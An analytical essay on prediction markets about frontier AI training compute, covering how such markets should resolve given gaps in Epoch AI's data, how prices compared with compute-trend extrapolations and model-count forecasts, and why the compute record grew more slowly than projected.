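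But traders then have to predict what Epoch will publish. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a developer completes a large enough run, and a 50% chance that Epoch then lists it above the threshold in time. The market should trade at about 30%, plus a little for the chance that Epoch overestimates a smaller run and lists it above the threshold. Someone who reads the price as the chance of the run itself will underestimate that chance by about half.

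The gaps in Epoch's data make this a serious problem. Epoch has a compute figure for only 38% of the models in its database. Many of the models without one are small or old, but in mid-2025 they included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Errors can also affect several models at once. For example, a mistake about Anthropic's smaller models would carry over to Epoch's figure for Claude Opus 4.

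Epoch's staff may also know an estimate before it is public, and Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch, opened the GPT-5 market that relies on its database. Because the markets use play money, there is little temptation to trade on an unpublished estimate, but the price in a market with 17 traders would move a lot if one of them had seen it.

Epoch is still the best default, provided that the market gives it enough time and has a fallback for models it leaves blank.

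### A model rule

A creator could avoid most of these faults with a rule like this:

> This market resolves YES if a model released to the public by 31 December 2027 used at least 1e27 FLOP in training. Pretraining and post-training count, in any number format, as does the training of any model it was built on. Experiments and synthetic data generation do not count. The market uses the developer's published total or limit for that named model if it settles whether the model reached 1e27 FLOP. Otherwise it uses Epoch AI's listed figure, whatever its confidence label. If Epoch lists none, it uses the median of at least two independent published estimates that show their arithmetic. All figures are taken as they stand on 31 December 2028. If no model qualifies on these figures, the market resolves NO.

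The extra year gives Epoch time to fill gaps and correct early estimates. Resolving NO at the end avoids the distortion N/A causes, but it will sometimes be wrong because nobody disclosed a run that crossed the threshold. With the same one-year wait, BayesianTom's 1e27 entry would resolve at the end of December 2026, almost certainly as NO.

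## How prices and results compare with the compute trend

A NO on that entry would have surprised anyone who simply extended the compute trend from early 2025. The training compute of the largest models has grown by a fairly steady factor each year, so a forecaster needs only a starting model and a growth rate:

years to threshold = ln(threshold ÷ starting compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP, and 1e26 is 4.76 times that. At fivefold growth a year, an increase of that size takes ln(4.76) ÷ ln(5) = 1.56 ÷ 1.61 = 0.97 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The trend line reaches 1e26 in early March 2024. Its level on any other date is the starting compute multiplied by the growth factor raised to the number of years since GPT-4's release.

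### Grok-3 came late but close to the line

Grok-3 crossed 1e26 FLOP in February 2025, almost a year after the trend line did, but the line's value on its release date, 4.7e26, was close to Epoch AI's first estimate of 4.6e26 for the model. In a later table covering models up to September 2025, Epoch lowered Grok-3 to 3.5e26, which is closer to what the chip count supports, and raised GPT-4.5 from 6.4e25 to 2.1e26. The new GPT-4.5 figure is consistent with Epoch's estimate that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the low ends of both ranges give 1.2e26 at 40% utilisation, so GPT-4.5 very probably crossed 1e26 too.

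A growth rate fitted after February 2025 may include Grok-3, which would make the agreement partly circular. Epoch AI published rates that avoid this problem because they use data only up to May 2024. Training compute grew 4.2-fold a year from 2018 among models that ranked in the top ten by compute at release, and 5.0-fold a year from mid-2020 among the largest language models (90% interval 3.1 to 7.3).

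| Starting model | Yearly growth | Line reaches 1e26 | Line at Grok-3's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.1× | July 2024 | 1.9e26 |
| GPT-4 | 4.2× | April 2024 | 3.4e26 |
| GPT-4 | 5.0× | March 2024 | 4.7e26 |
| GPT-4 | 7.3× | December 2023 | 9.7e26 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0e25, December 2023) | 5.0× | May 2024 | 3.5e26 |

The 4.2-fold rate, which was estimated without Grok-3, almost exactly matches the revised Grok-3 figure. But even the slowest rate in the table puts the crossing more than six months too early.

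The reason is that the recorded frontier, the largest training compute Epoch lists for any model released so far, rises in steps. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra set a record of 5.0e25 in December 2023, and no model in the table beat it during 2024. xAI then built a much larger data centre, and Grok-3 raised the record sevenfold. At fivefold yearly growth, a sevenfold rise takes a little over 14 months, which is how long Gemini's record had stood. The trend line passed 1e26 during those months, but the record didn't pass it until Grok-3's release. Someone who bet on a crossing by the end of 2024 would have lost despite being right about the trend.

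Epoch tested its growth rates in a similar way, starting from GPT-3, which used 3e23 FLOP in May 2020. Fourfold growth a year gives 4e25 for December 2023 and fivefold gives 8e25. Gemini Ultra's 5e25 falls between them. This test is easier than a real forecast because Epoch derived the rates partly from the models being predicted. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones, which would have put the December 2023 frontier between 1.8e25 and 2.7e26. That 15-fold range would have been little help to a trader choosing between ranges that each span a factor of three.

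### Since Grok-3

If training compute grew fivefold a year from Epoch AI's original figure for Grok-3, it would reach 1e27 FLOP in August 2025, or in October 2025 from the revised figure. The projection from the revised figure was 4.4e27 FLOP by mid-September 2026, about nine times the 5e26 of Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest known run. By early December, the projection was 6.3e27. There is no public evidence of a run near that size.

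Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, still puts compute growth at fivefold a year. That figure is an average since 2020, so a year without a new record hardly changes it. The dashboard also puts the total rise since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which would take 5.7 years at that rate. If the period starts in January 2020, it ends around September 2025, so the fit may include few models newer than Grok 4.

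A ninefold gap doesn't prove that the trend has ended. The record was also about nine times below the line from GPT-4 the day before Grok-3's release, and Grok-3 closed most of that gap. GPT-6 Astra probably didn't do the same. The two estimates from its hardware, 8e26 and 1.6e27 FLOP, put it 5.5 and 2.8 times below the line from Grok-3, respectively. These estimates imply that the frontier has grown 1.7- to 2.6-fold a year since Grok-3, unless another developer has trained a larger model.

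In the next table, the third column extends the revised Grok-3 figure at fivefold growth to the date that matters for each question.

| Question | Date | Line on that date | Price or forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 above 4.5e26 | August 2025 | 7.4e26 | 60%, June 2025, 17 traders | Very likely no |
| Public model at 1e27 | End of 2025 | 1.4e27 | 57%, October 2025, 44 traders on the whole list | Almost certainly no |
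| Epoch estimate above 5e27 | End of 2026 | 7.1e27 | Below 74%, June 2026, 248 traders on the whole list | Very likely no |
| U.S. model above 1e27 (RAND) | 1 June 2027 | 1.4e28 | 81%, December 2025 | Open |

In every case the trend line is above the threshold. If traders had fully trusted it, prices would have been close to 100%, so they were already allowing for delays or gaps in the data. In the first two cases they didn't allow enough. The RAND forecast may turn out better, because its deadline is about 20 months after the trend line reached 1e27 and Astra may already have qualified.

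### The GPT-5 market

Besiroglu's first version of the GPT-5 market had uneven ranges, some of which overlapped. When a trader asked what would happen if the answer fell into two of them, he redrew them so that each was about three times as high as the one before. Another trader then sold, because the answers were no longer the ones they had bet on. Manifold showed these prices in June 2025, with 17 traders:

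| GPT-5 training compute | Price | Log score if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5e25 | 1.1% | −4.51 |
| 5e25 to 1.5e26 | 10% | −2.30 |
| 1.5e26 to 4.5e26 | 28% | −1.27 |
| 4.5e26 to 1.4e27 | 31% | −1.17 |
| 1.4e27 to 4e27 | 22% | −1.51 |
| Above 4e27 | 7% | −2.66 |

The middle of this distribution is about 6.6e26 FLOP. One trader's reasoning led to a slightly higher estimate of about 1e27. Grok-3 had used 4.6e26, frontier compute was doubling about every five months, and GPT-5 would probably follow Grok-3 by four to seven months, which gives between 8e26 and 1.2e27. Extrapolating from OpenAI's earlier models gives an even higher estimate of about 2e27, because each whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times the compute of the one before.

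Both arguments assume that OpenAI would try to set a compute record with GPT-5. OpenAI had already made its large model, GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks may have begun as an attempt at GPT-5. In September 2025, Epoch concluded that GPT-5 had very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. With GPT-4.5 at 2.1e26 FLOP, that makes the top three ranges, which together had 60% of the probability, very unlikely.

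In June, traders could have made a better comparison by looking at the compute used for leading products instead of the largest training run. Most of the best-performing models released since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than about 6e25 FLOP. The models with the most compute were often not the best ones. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than most but didn't clearly outperform its rivals. A trader who made this comparison would have bought the 10% answer.

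Epoch's later median estimate for GPT-5 was about 5e25 FLOP, which is the boundary between the two lowest ranges. Under the rules, a value on a boundary counts toward the higher range, so an estimate of 5e25 would make "5e25 to 1.5e26" correct, while 4.9e25 would make the lowest range correct. The uncertainty in the estimate is far greater than this 2% difference, but the difference has a large effect on payouts. A winning share bought at the June price would return about 91 times its cost in the lowest range and ten times in the next one.

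Resolving the market also requires a figure from Epoch's database if OpenAI doesn't publish one. Epoch's table of models up to September 2025 has figures for two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August, but not for GPT-5. Besiroglu would therefore have to wait for a database entry or accept an Epoch estimate published elsewhere.

The log score in the table is the natural logarithm of the probability that traders gave to the correct answer, so scores closer to zero are better. If 5e25 to 1.5e26 is correct, the market scores −2.30, which is worse than the −1.79 it would have scored by giving all six ranges equal odds. The log score ignores how close the other ranges were to the correct one. The ranked probability score gives credit for near misses by comparing the running totals of the probabilities with the result, and lower scores are better. The market also does worse on this measure,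 scoring 1.25 against 0.86 for equal odds.

This is only one question, and events priced at 10% should happen one time in ten. Misses in the same direction across several independent markets would be stronger evidence about the traders. The 1e27 entry also missed in that direction, but its traders could have made the same mistake by relying on the same trend.

### How many models have passed 1e26

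The number of models above a compute threshold is another test of the trend, and it doesn't depend on a single record. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 10 models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. It projected each year's largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, then placed the other models below it in the same proportions as in the past. The main scenario assumed the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year. The count for the start of 2027 is about 10 in a conservative scenario, where developers finish the data centres they are already building but then stop increasing their investment, and 80 in an aggressive scenario.

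Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total compute available for AI. They assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes.

| Forecast by Kumar and Manning | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 1e26 | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) |
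| Models above 1e27 | 0 (0 to 0) | 2 (0 to 5) |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. Epoch AI's table up to September 2025 lists three models above 1e26 FLOP: Grok-3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Adding Claude Opus 4, which Epoch speculatively estimated at 1.5e26, would make four. The count could also be lower, because Epoch's projection counts a model and its post-trained versions as one. If Grok 4 is Grok-3 with more reinforcement learning, the table contains only two separate runs.

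The count of three or four models by September is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of the year and well below Epoch's figure of 10. Missing estimates explain part of the shortfall. If Epoch's coverage was still 63%, as it was for the notable base models of 2023, four listed models would mean about six in total.

The forecasts for the end of 2026 look harder to meet now that Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, one reader guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were all below the threshold and that Mythos, Fable and perhaps Opus 5.5 were above it. If so, Anthropic, a leading developer, may have added only two or three models to the count in a year when Epoch expected about 20 in total.

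Kumar and Manning did much better on 1e27. At least 95% of their simulations had no released model above 1e27 FLOP by the end of 2025, while Manifold traders still gave one a 57% chance that October. Their advantage came from expecting the largest run to take a smaller share of all training compute as more developers entered, rather than extending the trend line from Grok-3. That share was typically about 16%, compared with 37% for Gemini Ultra in 2023. On those assumptions, the largest run would be about 3.6e26 FLOP in 2025, close to the revised figure for Grok-3, and 1.5e27 in 2026, close to the higher estimate for Astra.

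### Why the record fell behind

The best-documented explanation is that developers found cheaper ways to improve their models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the post-training methods behind reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer using these methods could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, with $2 million on post-training in both cases, and get the same performance. The saving varies by benchmark, but it explains why OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more time and experiments, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

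This saving should have been temporary. Post-training started at about 1% of pretraining compute, and by one estimate it grows tenfold every four months. At that pace it would equal pretraining after eight months, and each further increase would be expensive. Epoch therefore expected growth in training compute to resume and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. Astra almost certainly used more than GPT-4.5.

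Pretraining has also become more efficient. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The loss has kept falling, even though most of the company's 2026 models stayed below 1e26 FLOP. A few larger models could account for some of the fall. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, credits algorithms for much of the recent progress, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its models may be a poor guide to theirs.

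Efficiency is a better explanation for the small size of many leading models than for the slow growth of the compute record. A single developer can set a new record by training one very large model, and a developer with better methods could also use them on a larger run.

The second explanation is that developers spend their compute on other things. This would slow the trend only if the share going to final training runs fell. At OpenAI that share was only about a tenth of research compute in 2024, and it apparently fell with GPT-5. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Epoch AI estimates that total compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Since chips also deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each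 year, both companies could have kept their largest runs growing at roughly the old rate. Unless they trained something large without disclosing it, they must have put more compute into experiments, serving customers or other models instead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly publish how they divide their compute, which would help show whether the share going to the largest runs has fallen.

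The third explanation is secrecy. McCandlish says that developers keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. If Astra used between 8e26 and 1.6e27 FLOP, the recorded frontier is too low by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2, which would account for about a fifth to a half of the ninefold gap on a logarithmic scale. A hidden run large enough to match the old trend is physically possible. Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, enough for 4.7e27 FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation. But xAI would have to use the whole site for one run, and there is no sign that it has.

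Limits on computing capacity and training time may also be slowing growth in the largest runs. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Training compute used to grow faster, at fivefold a year, partly because developers trained for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Without them, fivefold growth would fall to about 2.9-fold. Epoch expected this slowdown after 2027, but growth of 2.6-fold since Grok-3 would be consistent with an earlier start.

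The next markets depend heavily on the growth rate. From 1.6e27 FLOP in September 2026, training compute would reach 5e27 around June 2027 if it returned to fivefold growth a year, or in late 2027 if it grew 2.6-fold a year. If the next record comes in one large step, the crossing could come months later still.
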